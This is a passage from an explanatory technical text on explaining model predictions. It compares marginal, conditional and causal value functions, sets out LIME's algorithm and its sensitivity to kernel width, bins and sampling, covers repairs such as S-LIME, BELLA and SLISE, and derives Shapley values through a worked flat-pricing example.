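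The cause was the sampling itself, which created new outliers. When the program filled the gaps in one point with values from a point with a different hidden value, the mixture broke the usual agreement between the features, and the detector correctly reported an outlier. Outlier detectors are an especially hard case for marginal sampling because their task is to react to unusual combinations, so the error rates may not carry over to other models.

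Conditional sampling also has a clear interpretation if the model predicts well, because v(S) then approximates the best possible prediction from the features in S alone. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, with a model that predicted from ten yes-or-no answers whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 coalitions and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results matched the original model's conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data, but not its marginal ones.

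Covert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the laws of probability. If v(S) is the model's estimate for someone who knows only the features in S, then only conditional sampling is consistent with both the model and the real distribution of the data. The other rules are consistent at best with an imaginary distribution. A fixed reference, for example, fits a distribution in which every absent feature always has its reference value. The argument is sound, but it depends on reading v(S) as such an estimate, and someone who wants to know how the function responds to its inputs has no reason to do so.

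### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither rule is better in general. Marginal sampling is true to the model because it credits only the features that the model uses, while conditional sampling is true to the data because it spreads credit over all features that carry the same information.

Their example for the first case is a bank that rejects loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending company to predict whether a borrower would default, and ranked the features for each applicant by their Shapley values. Then they set up to ten features to their average values, in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one, as expected, because setting a feature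 to its mean changes the log-odds of a logistic regression by exactly the feature's marginal share. The result still matters to applicants, because conditional shares can lead them to work on a feature that the bank's model ignores.

For the second case, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and trained a linear model with a method that tends to pick only one gene from a group of similar ones. Ranking the genes by conditional shares recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal shares. A biologist looking for genes to test cares little which of several similar genes a particular model picked.

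However, they found a faster solution to the same problem. Marginal shares worked about as well when the model was trained with a different method, which spreads the weight over similar genes. Training that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. This suggests that someone who wants to learn about the data may do better to choose a suitable model than to change the explanation.

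A third experiment shows that conditional shares depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, it received a substantial share and the shares of the other features shrank. This property can help detect indirect discrimination. A model may never receive an applicant's sex but still reconstruct it from other features, and a conditional attribution can reveal this, whereas a marginal one gives sex a share of zero. The same property produces the false alarm that worries Sundararajan and Najmi. A non-zero conditional share shows that a feature carries information about the prediction, but an auditor needs a marginal attribution or a direct test to find out whether the model uses it.

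Researchers have not settled on a default value function. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional sampling as the standard in the field, while Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, call the marginal value function standard. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favors conditional sampling, arguing that the other rules put too much weight on the model's algebraic form. In the example of the two copies, those rules distinguish x₁ from x₂ although the two are identical in the data. An attribution is therefore ambiguous unless its value function is named, even if it has a familiar name such as SHAP.

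### Estimating what is consistent

Marginal sampling requires only a list of rows, but conditional sampling requires knowing which values go together for every possible coalition. The obvious method is to search the data for rows that match the explained input on the present features. This works for a few yes-or-no features but fails for precise measurements, because no other flat in the data has an area of exactly 80.37 square metres.

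Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if every value of the explained input is unique, any single feature is enough to identify its row. The first feature added then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the later ones get nothing. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same share, regardless of the model. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would make all ten shares equal. Accepting rows that are merely close to the explained input avoids this, but the shares then depend on how close the rows must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried limits of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and got different results.

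Other methods build a model of the data. Some assume that the features follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, for which the conditional averages have a formula. Frye and colleagues trained a generative network to produce plausible values for any set of absent features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses networks already trained on many different tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training.

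A second method from Frye and colleagues trains a network to predict the black box's output from incomplete inputs, with a special value marking the gaps, so the missing features don't have to be filled in. If the training minimises the squared error, the best possible network returns exactly the conditional average, which gives v(S) in one step, without sampling. Covert and colleagues tested a network of this kind on census data, comparing several methods against models trained separately for every coalition. The network came closest to those models on average but occasionally made large errors.

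All these methods replace one source of error with another, because their queries are realistic only if the model of the data is good. Such a model is harder to build or check when there are more features. Chen and colleagues hope to avoid the problem by describing the inputs in terms of independent underlying factors, for which marginal and conditional sampling are the same. This requires finding those factors first, and they may be harder to understand than features such as area or age.

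### Using the causes among the features

Both rules ignore the direction of influence between features. Suppose the table also lists heating costs, which are higher in old buildings. If the program keeps a flat's age and fills in the heating costs, it makes sense to choose costs that are typical for that age, as conditional sampling does. But if the program keeps high heating costs and fills in the age, conditional sampling chooses a high age, even though heating costs don't affect how old a building is.

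Causal value functions fill in values by following the causes:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The word "do" means that someone sets the values instead of observing them. Absent features that the present ones affect change accordingly, and the other absent features keep their usual distribution. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for marginal sampling, but they apply it to the model's input fields, which have no effect on one another. Here it applies to the features of the real object. This makes the terminology confusing. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" only for the causal rule, while many other works use it for the marginal one.

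In the example of the two copies, the causal rule can agree with either marginal or conditional sampling, depending on which feature causes the other. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₂ has no effect on x₁ or on the output, so the shares are 1 and 0, as in marginal sampling. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, so each gets ½, as in conditional sampling. The data and the model are identical in both cases, so querying the model cannot show which answer is right. The person must supply a diagram of the causes, and a wrong diagram produces wrong shares.

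*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several variants that use such a diagram differently and finds fault with each. Asymmetric Shapley values consider only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects. Sun and colleagues object that a cause then never gets credit for what it achieves jointly with its effect. In the house-price model, if area always arrived before the station, the extra 10 that the two produce together would always go to the station. Shapley Flow credits the paths along which influence travels through the diagram, but according to Sun and colleagues it neglects the part of a feature's value that doesn't come from its causes. For example, if an old flat has low heating costs because of a new boiler, the heating costs should get some credit of their own.

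Their own method, DAG-SHAP, scores each arrow in the diagram, so a feature's direct influence on the output is scored separately from its influence through another feature. These scores are more informative if the diagram is correct, but they also depend more heavily on it. All of these attributions explain a model's prediction, so they don't necessarily reveal causes in the world.

### How much the choice changes the result

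Covert and colleagues compared several fills in practice, combining each with several ways of summarising the effects. Their first model predicted from twelve census features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and they explained its predictions for 256 people. Replacing absent features with their mean or most common value, or drawing values evenly from each feature's whole range, gave very different attributions from most of the other fills. Marginal sampling and approximations of conditional sampling gave fairly similar results. Drawing all the absent features from one row gave almost the same attributions as drawing each from a separate row, which suggests that the features depended only weakly on one another or that the model did not use the dependencies.

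The choice mattered much more for images of digits, where neighbouring pixels are closely related. It also affected the tests meant to show which explanation is best. One common test removes pixels in order of their attributed importance and measures how much the network's error grows. A good attribution should produce a large error quickly. But the test also needs a method for removing pixels. Covert and colleagues ran it on 100 digits, using Shapley values from two value functions and the two corresponding removal methods. Higher scores are better.

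| Value function behind the attribution | Test sets pixels to zero | Test approximates conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels set to zero | 10.29 | 0.47 |
| Approximate conditional sampling | 4.44 | 3.15 |

Each attribution won by a wide margin on the test that used its own definition of "absent". So a claim that one value function is more faithful than another means little unless the test removes features in a way that suits the purpose of the explanation.

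Changing the reference within a single rule can have equally large effects. If the reference flat had 100 square metres rather than 60, switching in the explained flat's area would lower the price by 60 without a station or 70 with one, instead of raising it by those amounts.

Averaging over a data set doesn't remove this dependence, because the data set then acts as the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the sum x₁ + x₂, where each feature is independently 1 or 2. Suppose x₁ is 2 in 90 per cent of cases and x₂ is 2 in 10 per cent. For the input (2, 2), x₁ gets a share of 0.1 and x₂ a share of 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a defect, but Janzing and colleagues think it is reasonable, since an unusual value explains more of the output's difference from the average. Their view fits what the attribution measures, but someone who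 sees only the two numbers could easily conclude that the model gives more weight to x₂.

The freedom to choose a reference can also be useful. For a rejected loan applicant, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get a share of zero, and the whole difference goes to features the applicant can change, such as a missing school diploma. However, somebody has to choose the reference, and the applicant has to understand it. If no single reference stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi recommend averaging over many.

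## Fitting a simple model to the answers: LIME

The rule for absent features determines which inputs the program sends to the model, but the program still has to turn the outputs into one number per feature. Removing features one at a time works badly when they interact. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead queries the model on many altered versions of the input and fits a small linear model, called a surrogate, to the outputs, giving the most weight to versions close to the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues give examples with text and image classifiers, but LIME also works for regression.

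### The algorithm step by step

The program starts by choosing readable features, such as words or image patches. It describes each altered input by a list z′ of ones and zeros, where 1 means that a feature keeps its original value, so the list for the original input x is all ones. To draw a sample, the program picks at random how many features to keep and then which ones. It converts the list into a real input z, for instance by greying out the patches marked 0, and records the model's output f(z).

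Each output gets a weight that depends on the distance D between the altered input and the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This is the exponential kernel. An unaltered input has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.

The program then looks for the surrogate g that minimises

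L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = sum over the samples of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

L is a weighted squared loss that measures how far the surrogate's outputs are from the model's. Ω penalises complexity. For linear surrogates, it is zero if at most K features have non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, so K limits the number of features in the explanation. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so LIME chooses them approximately using the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. As the penalty relaxes, features enter the regression one after another. LIME keeps K of them and refits their coefficients without the penalty.

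In one example from 2016, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 per cent of test messages, but LIME's surrogate for one message relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would not hold elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people choose and repair classifiers.

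The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the time per query, but not on the size of the training data. In 2016, using 5,000 samples, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest that combined 1,000 decision trees. It took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

### A surrogate for the flat

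The flat has only three features, so the program can use all eight coalitions instead of a random sample. Suppose each absent feature divides the weight by three. This is the exponential kernel with a width of about 0.95, if D² is the number of absent features. Weighted least squares then gives

surrogate price = 244.375 + 67.5·area + 20·age + 77.5·station

where each feature is 1 if it has the flat's value and 0 if it has the reference's.

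| Features at the flat's values | Weight | Model's price | Surrogate's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| all (the flat) | 1 | 410 | 409.375 |
| area, station | 1/3 | 390 | 389.375 |
| age, station | 1/3 | 340 | 341.875 |
| area, age | 1/3 | 330 | 331.875 |
| station | 1/9 | 320 | 321.875 |
| area | 1/9 | 310 | 311.875 |
| age | 1/9 | 270 | 264.375 |
| none (the reference) | 1/27 | 250 | 244.375 |

The larger area adds 60 to the price without a station and 70 with one, but a linear surrogate has only one coefficient for area. Coalitions that include the station carry three quarters of the total weight, so the coefficient is 60 plus three quarters of the extra 10, or 67.5. The surrogate is least accurate where the weights are small, and it underprices the reference by more than 5.

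The coefficients add up to 165 and the gap is 160, so they aren't strictly shares of the gap. If the person wants only two features (K = 2), the program drops age. The coefficients of area and station stay the same in this example, but the surrogate's predicted price for the flat becomes 404.375.

Even with all three features, the surrogate misses the price it is meant to explain by 0.625. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically misses the model's prediction in both classification and regression. They propose surrogates with at most K features that must reproduce the explained prediction exactly. To evaluate a surrogate, they take the inputs for which it gives the same output as for the explained input, and measure how much the model's outputs for these inputs differ from the explained prediction. Their surrogates consistently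 had smaller errors than LIME's on this measure, though LIME sometimes fitted the sampled outputs better because its surrogates don't have to reproduce the explained prediction.

Requiring the surrogate to match the model exactly at one point can distort its coefficients. If the flat's surrogate has to return 410, the best coefficients become about 67.9, 20.4 and 77.9. The coefficient for age is now more than 20, although the effect of age in the model is exactly 20 in every coalition.

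### How wide is "local"?

The factor of three was an arbitrary choice, and the coefficients depend on it.

| Weight factor per absent feature | Area | Age | Station | Surrogate's price for the flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all queries count equally) | 65 | 20 | 75 | 407.5 |
| 1/3 | 67.5 | 20 | 77.5 | 409.4 |
| 1/10 | 69.1 | 20 | 79.1 | 409.9 |
| almost 0 | 70 | 20 | 80 | 410 |

With a very narrow kernel, LIME gives the same scores as removing one feature at a time. With equal weights, the coefficients add up to exactly 160, but only because the model has no joint effect of more than two features. The kernel width therefore determines how LIME divides the interaction, and we cannot tell from the model or the data which division is right.

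LIME's software picks a width automatically. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the version for tables, where an altered row with k changed columns has the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)) for a width ν. It gives the default width for d columns as √(0.75d), so a row with every column changed has a weight of 0.51 for any d. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as ¾√d, which makes the weight 0.41. With either default, a row that shares nothing with the original still counts about half as much as the original, so the default explanation is not very local.

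Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless consider the default satisfactory, because narrow kernels cause worse problems. With a narrow kernel, almost all samples have negligible weights, and a penalty in the software pulls the coefficients towards zero. At intermediate widths, a coefficient can even change sign. For a non-linear model they trained on wine data, whether a feature counted for or against the prediction depended on the kernel width, which few users look at.

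Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), found a similar problem in a simplified version of LIME that weights samples by the distance between the actual values. In its example, the model is 10x₁ − 10x₂, so both features matter equally. With a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and with a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. The default software doesn't have this particular fault, because its coefficients for a linear model don't depend on the width.

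### When no straight line fits

A linear surrogate can fail altogether if the model is strongly non-linear near the input. Suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise, and the input being explained has both. With equal weights, the best linear surrogate has two coefficients of zero and predicts 0.5 for every input. Dividing a sample's weight by three for each absent feature changes both coefficients to −0.5, which still doesn't convey the rule.

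A measure of fit can at least warn the person. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends a local version of R², the usual measure of how well a regression fits:

R² = 1 − (sum of π·(f − g)²) / (sum of π·(f − f̄)²)

Here f̄ is the weighted mean of the model's outputs. With the factor of one third, R² is 0.998 for the flat's surrogate and 0.4 for the surrogate of the "exactly one" rule, which scores 0 with equal weights. Computing R² takes no extra queries, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind. But a high score only means that the surrogate fits the sampled inputs, which may be unrealistic combinations that the model will never receive in use.

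*Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces LIME's straight line with a regression that can follow curves, and samples more tightly around the input. On data sets about diabetes and wine, its predictions matched those of three kinds of classifier more closely than LIME's did. However, its explanations are longer and harder to read, since a feature's effect is no longer one number.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth image models, the coefficients of LIME's linear surrogate roughly equal the integrated gradients summed over each patch. LIME can therefore use queries alone to approximate a method that needs access to the network's internals.

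### Bins in table columns

For tables, the default software adds a step that can completely change the explanation. It divides each column's values into four bins with equal numbers of training rows, so a readable feature might be "area between 60 and 80 square metres" instead of "area". To create an altered row, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from that bin. A feature counts as kept if the new value is in the same bin as the original.

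Any two flats that fall into the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model prices them differently. Garreau and von Luxburg derive what LIME returns when the number of samples is large. For a linear model with coefficient βⱼ on feature j, the surrogate's coefficient is

βⱼ × (mean value in the input's own bin − average of the means of the other bins)

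For a linear model, the coefficient LIME gives each feature is proportional to the model's own coefficient. LIME gives zero to features that the model ignores, whether or not the model is linear.

The formula also shows how much the coefficients depend on the bins. Suppose the areas of flats are spread evenly between 40 and 120 square metres and the price rises by 3 thousand per square metre. The four bins have means of 50, 70, 90 and 110. A flat of 79 square metres falls into the second bin, so its coefficient for area is 3 × (70 − 83.3) = −40. A flat of 81 square metres falls into the third, so its coefficient is 3 × (90 − 76.7) = +40, although the two flats differ in price by only 6 thousand. With five bins, both flats fall into the middle one, whose mean of 80 equals the average of the other bins' means, and the coefficient for area is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect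 on a linear model with ten features. Changing from four bins to five moved all ten coefficients close to zero for an input in the middle of the data.

Bins also distort which rows count as near the explained input. A row can share a bin with that input in one column and be far away in all the others. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a decision tree whose output was flat except for one bump. Inputs far from the bump still got a large coefficient for a feature if they were in line with the bump along that feature. Garreau and von Luxburg expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because alignments are then rarer. A user can switch the bins off, but then loses the statements about ranges that make the explanation easy to read.

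### Different answers from run to run

The flat's surrogate is the same on every run because the program uses all eight coalitions. With 30 features there are more than a billion, so LIME draws a different random sample of a few thousand on each run. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to tell benign from malignant breast tumours using 30 features. They had LIME explain the same prediction 100 times, using 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time, and only three features appeared consistently.

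They also compared pairs of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five features score 0.67 if they share four and 0.25 if they share two. The table shows averages over 20 runs for the tumour classifier and for a neural network that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. S-LIME is their repaired version of LIME.

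| Features compared | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| first two | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| first three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| first four | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| first five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The sepsis network had 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 times), and LIME's explanations of it were nearly useless. A doctor who ran LIME twice on the same patient would usually have seen a different main reason each time. The scores for a second patient were even lower.

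More samples reduce the variation, but the number required can be enormous. *GLIME* (2023) proves an upper bound on the number of samples LIME needs to come close to its long-run answer. The bound grows exponentially with the number of features and rises steeply as the kernel narrows. It may be far above what is necessary in practice, but most samples do get very little weight. With 20 features and a factor of one third per absent feature, a sample with half its features absent has a weight of 1/59,049, so nearly all the queries are wasted. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that the only effective way to speed LIME up is to make fewer queries, which makes the explanations less consistent.

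### Repairs

S-LIME checks during the calculation whether it has enough samples. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates and tests whether their order would probably stay the same with a new set of samples. If not, it estimates how many samples the test needs and starts again. If the stronger candidate's lead is half what the test requires, the test needs four times as many samples. Two equally important features would keep the test going for ever, so Zhou and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 samples for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis.

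S-LIME clearly makes repeated runs agree. However, ordinary LIME had only 1,000 samples in these comparisons, so they don't show how much the test improves on simply making more queries from the start. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not approximate the sepsis network well. If it doesn't, S-LIME will give the same poor explanation on every run.

Other repairs change where the samples come from. GLIME draws them near the input. For the flat, a program could keep each feature with a probability of three quarters and weight all the answers equally, which leads to the same coefficients in the long run without wasting queries on inputs that get almost no weight. DLIME removes the randomness by clustering the training data and fitting the surrogate to real rows near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) acknowledges that this makes the explanation stable but notes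 that the fit may be bad where there are few training rows. DLIME also needs access to training data, which an outsider who can only query the model may not have. OptiLIME looks for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. Zhou and colleagues object that this doesn't make the explanation more stable at any given width.

A person without any of these tools can run LIME several times and compare the results. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions are statistically equal. The *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses two indices to compare runs, one for whether they select the same features and one for whether they give those features similar weights. Both are useful because a feature can appear in every run but with very different weights.

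### Uncertainty estimates for the weights

Bayesian versions of LIME report how uncertain each coefficient is. They start from a prior, a range of coefficients considered plausible before any queries, and narrow it using the black box's answers. BayLIME uses prior beliefs about how important each feature is to make the explanation more consistent across repeated runs. BayesLIME reports an interval for each coefficient and makes further queries where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain.

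Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, set out the calculation. Let Z be the table of altered inputs, W their kernel weights, y the model's outputs and I the identity matrix. The estimated coefficients φ and the matrix V that describes their uncertainty are

φ = V Zᵀ W y, with V = (Zᵀ W Z + I)⁻¹

The I comes from the prior, which pulls the coefficients towards zero when there are few answers. The uncertainty of the coefficients is V multiplied by a noise estimate that grows when the surrogate fits badly.

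EAGLE, a method by Chugh and colleagues, chooses the next query z from a pool of candidates by maximising π(z)·zᵀVz. The kernel weight π(z) keeps the search near the input, and zᵀVz is large where the surrogate's prediction is still uncertain. BayesLIME's rule lacks the kernel weight, so it may choose distant inputs. V does not depend on the model's outputs y, so for a given kernel width these outputs do not affect what kind of queries EAGLE picks. Chugh and colleagues report that EAGLE gave more reproducible explanations than GLIME and BayesLIME on tables and images. They also prove that the total information gained from t queries about d features is at most 2d·log(1 + t/d). For ten features, going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries raises this limit by only about half.

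A Bayesian surrogate's intervals describe the uncertainty about the best-fitting line, given all the other choices, such as the kernel width and the bins. A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that those choices are appropriate. In the example of the flat, the eight answers contain no randomness, so repeating the calculation gives exactly the same coefficients. A Bayesian surrogate would still report some uncertainty, because it treats the interaction between area and station as noise.

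### Methods made for regression

People often want a regression model to give them an equation in the original units, into which they can put their own numbers, but LIME's bins and coalitions hide it. *BELLA* (Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek, 2023) provides such an equation for models that predict a quantity. It fits a linear model to real data points, without random sampling. It needs only a table of rows with the model's prediction for each, so it never sends the model an artificial input. It can also explain a column of observed house prices that no model produced.

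BELLA sorts the rows by their distance from the explained one and tries neighbourhoods of increasing size, starting with twice as many rows as there are features. For each size, it discards features that the others almost determine, lets the Lasso select among the rest, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the selected features. It scores the result by

R = 1 − δ/μ

where δ is the regression's mean squared error and μ is the error that would result from pairing its predictions with the rows at random. BELLA does not simply take the size with the highest R, because a regression on a handful of rows can fit well by luck. It computes a confidence interval for R and takes the size with the highest lower end, which favours large neighbourhoods.

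BELLA's explanation consists of an equation and the number of rows it covers. In one example, a model predicted that a telephone customer was worth 551 dollars to the company. BELLA's equation used four features, gave about 558 dollars, and also applied to 476 other customers.

Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with LIME, SHAP and MAPLE, an earlier method that uses a random forest to weight the training rows. They used each method to explain the predictions of a small neural network on twelve regression data sets. They set LIME to use the same number of features as BELLA. The table shows the median for time and averages for the other measures.

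| Measure | LIME | SHAP | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error at the explained points (normalised, lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share of training rows the explanation covers | 3.8% | 0% | 24.6% | 49.5% |
| Similarity of explanations for neighbouring inputs (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Median time in seconds | 2.16 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.6 |

BELLA halved LIME's error and gave more similar explanations to similar inputs. SHAP's error is always zero because its numbers add up to the prediction, and its coverage is zero because each explanation applies to only one input. Error and coverage therefore reflect the methods' purposes more than their quality. MAPLE was more accurate than BELLA but used more features. On a data set with 81 features, BELLA took 242 seconds per explanation, compared with 22 for LIME, because it works through the neighbourhoods one by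 one.

BELLA's wide coverage makes its explanations less local. On average an explanation covered half the training data, and on a data set about wind it covered all of it, so every prediction there got essentially the same global regression. The wide coverage also makes the explanations of neighbouring inputs look very similar. In another test, the black box was itself a linear regression, and BELLA recovered on average 85 per cent of its five most important features. That is fairly good, but a linear surrogate could in principle have matched this model exactly.

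SLISE, a method by Björklund and colleagues, also fits a linear model to real rows. The user sets a tolerance, and SLISE looks for the largest set of rows that a linear model with few features can fit within that tolerance. The model must pass exactly through the explained prediction. Because SLISE does not select rows by distance, the set can include rows that look quite different from the explained one but follow the same equation.

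Using only real rows avoids impossible flats but limits what we can learn about the model. Radulovic and colleagues concede that BELLA can only infer from similar cases which features may have contributed. Neither BELLA nor SLISE could distinguish the earlier example's two models, which use different copies of one feature, because their predictions differ only on artificial inputs.

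## Sharing out a prediction with Shapley values

LIME gave the flat's area a coefficient anywhere from 65 to 70, depending on the kernel width, because a linear surrogate has to fit the extra 10 from the larger area and the station into its separate terms. The Shapley value splits that amount according to a fixed rule, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for games in which players earn money together and have to share it. To explain a prediction, a program treats the features as players and the value function's output for each coalition as that coalition's earnings.

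### Orders of arrival

Suppose we change the reference flat into the explained flat by switching one feature at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in price when we switch it, which depends on which features we have already switched. We can switch three features in six orders, and the eight prices from the first section are enough to calculate the contributions for every order.

| Order of arrival | Area | Age | Station |
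|---|---|---|---|
| area, age, station | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| area, station, age | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| age, area, station | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| age, station, area | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| station, area, age | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| station, age, area | 70 | 20 | 70 |
| average (Shapley value) | 65 | 20 | 75 |

Every row adds up to 160 because the steps always lead from 250 to 410, so the averages add up to 160 too. The extra 10 goes to area or station, whichever comes later in the order. Each comes later in half the orders, so each gets an average of 5 from it.

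For d features there are d! orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1). If P is the set of features that arrive before feature i in a given order, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/d!) × sum over all orders of [v(P with i) − v(P)]

Many orders have the same P, so it is shorter to sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

|S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Those features can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. For area, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for age alone, 1/6 for the station alone and 1/3 for both. Multiplying the four differences by these weights gives 60/3 + 60/6 + 70/6 + 70/3 = 65. Removing one feature at a time uses only the last difference, and adding one at a time uses only the first.

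### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

Averaging over orders is one way to divide the gap. The usual argument for it is that no other rule meets the following four conditions, or axioms, where N is the set of all features and ∅ is the empty coalition.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole gap. | sum of φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares. | if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
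| Dummy | A feature that never changes the value gets nothing. | if v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
| Linearity | The shares for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of the separate shares. | φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w) |

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines the proof. It starts with very simple value functions that equal 1 if all the features in some set T are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T are dummies and get nothing. Those inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of such simple functions, so linearity determines all the remaining cases. For the flat, the sum is

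v = 250 + 60·[area] + 20·[age] + 70·[station] + 10·[area and station]

where a bracket equals 1 if everything named in it is present. The last term has two members, so each gets half of it, and the shares are 60 + 5, 20 and 70 + 5. The same holds for larger groups. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) give the general formula, in which a joint effect of k features always adds one k-th of its size to the share of each.

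Lundberg and Lee reached the Shapley value from a different set of conditions. Their "local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency, and "missingness" gives nothing to features that the explained input lacks. "Consistency" requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition. They adapted a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young but left out its symmetry condition, which they considered redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry restored. Without symmetry, the three conditions also allow a rule that always adds the features in the order area, age, station. This rule gives them shares of 60, 20 and 80, and always assigns the interaction to the station.

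### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's axioms apply to a given value function rather than to the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that people naturally read them as guarantees about the model. In the earlier example of two identical features, the model ignores x₂, but conditional sampling gives x₂ a share of ½. This breaks no axiom, because x₂ does change the conditional value function. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore give a separate uniqueness result for shares computed with a fixed reference, and its conditions do concern the model. One condition is that the shares must not change if a temperature is recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius.

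The theorem also doesn't determine what counts as a separate feature. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that adding an exact copy of a column can change the other features' shares under conditional sampling. Suppose the flat's table recorded the station twice, and either column was enough to reveal that a station is nearby. Area would then come before both station columns in only a third of the orders, so its share would rise from 65 to 66.7. The two station columns would get 36.7 each, and their total of 73.3 is less than the 75 that the single column received, although the prices are the same. An auditor who includes a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy will therefore report different numbers from one who includes only the sensitive feature.

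### A regression that returns the Shapley values

Shapley values seem to have little in common with LIME's fitted line, but a suitable regression returns them exactly. Charnes, Golany and colleagues (1988), in *Extremal Principle Solutions of Games in Characteristic Function Form*, proved this for games. The regression looks for the numbers φᵢ that minimise

sum over all S except ∅ and N of w(S)·(v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φᵢ over features in S)²

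while adding up to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are

w(S) = (d − 1) / (C(d, |S|)·|S|·(d − |S|))

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. With three features, all six coalitions in the sum have a weight of 1/3. The best fit for the flat is

surrogate price = 250 + 65·area + 20·age + 75·station

| Features at the flat's values | Model's price | Surrogate's price |
|---|---|---|
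| area | 310 | 315 |
| age | 270 | 270 |
| station | 320 | 325 |
| area, age | 330 | 335 |
| area, station | 390 | 390 |
| age, station | 340 | 345 |

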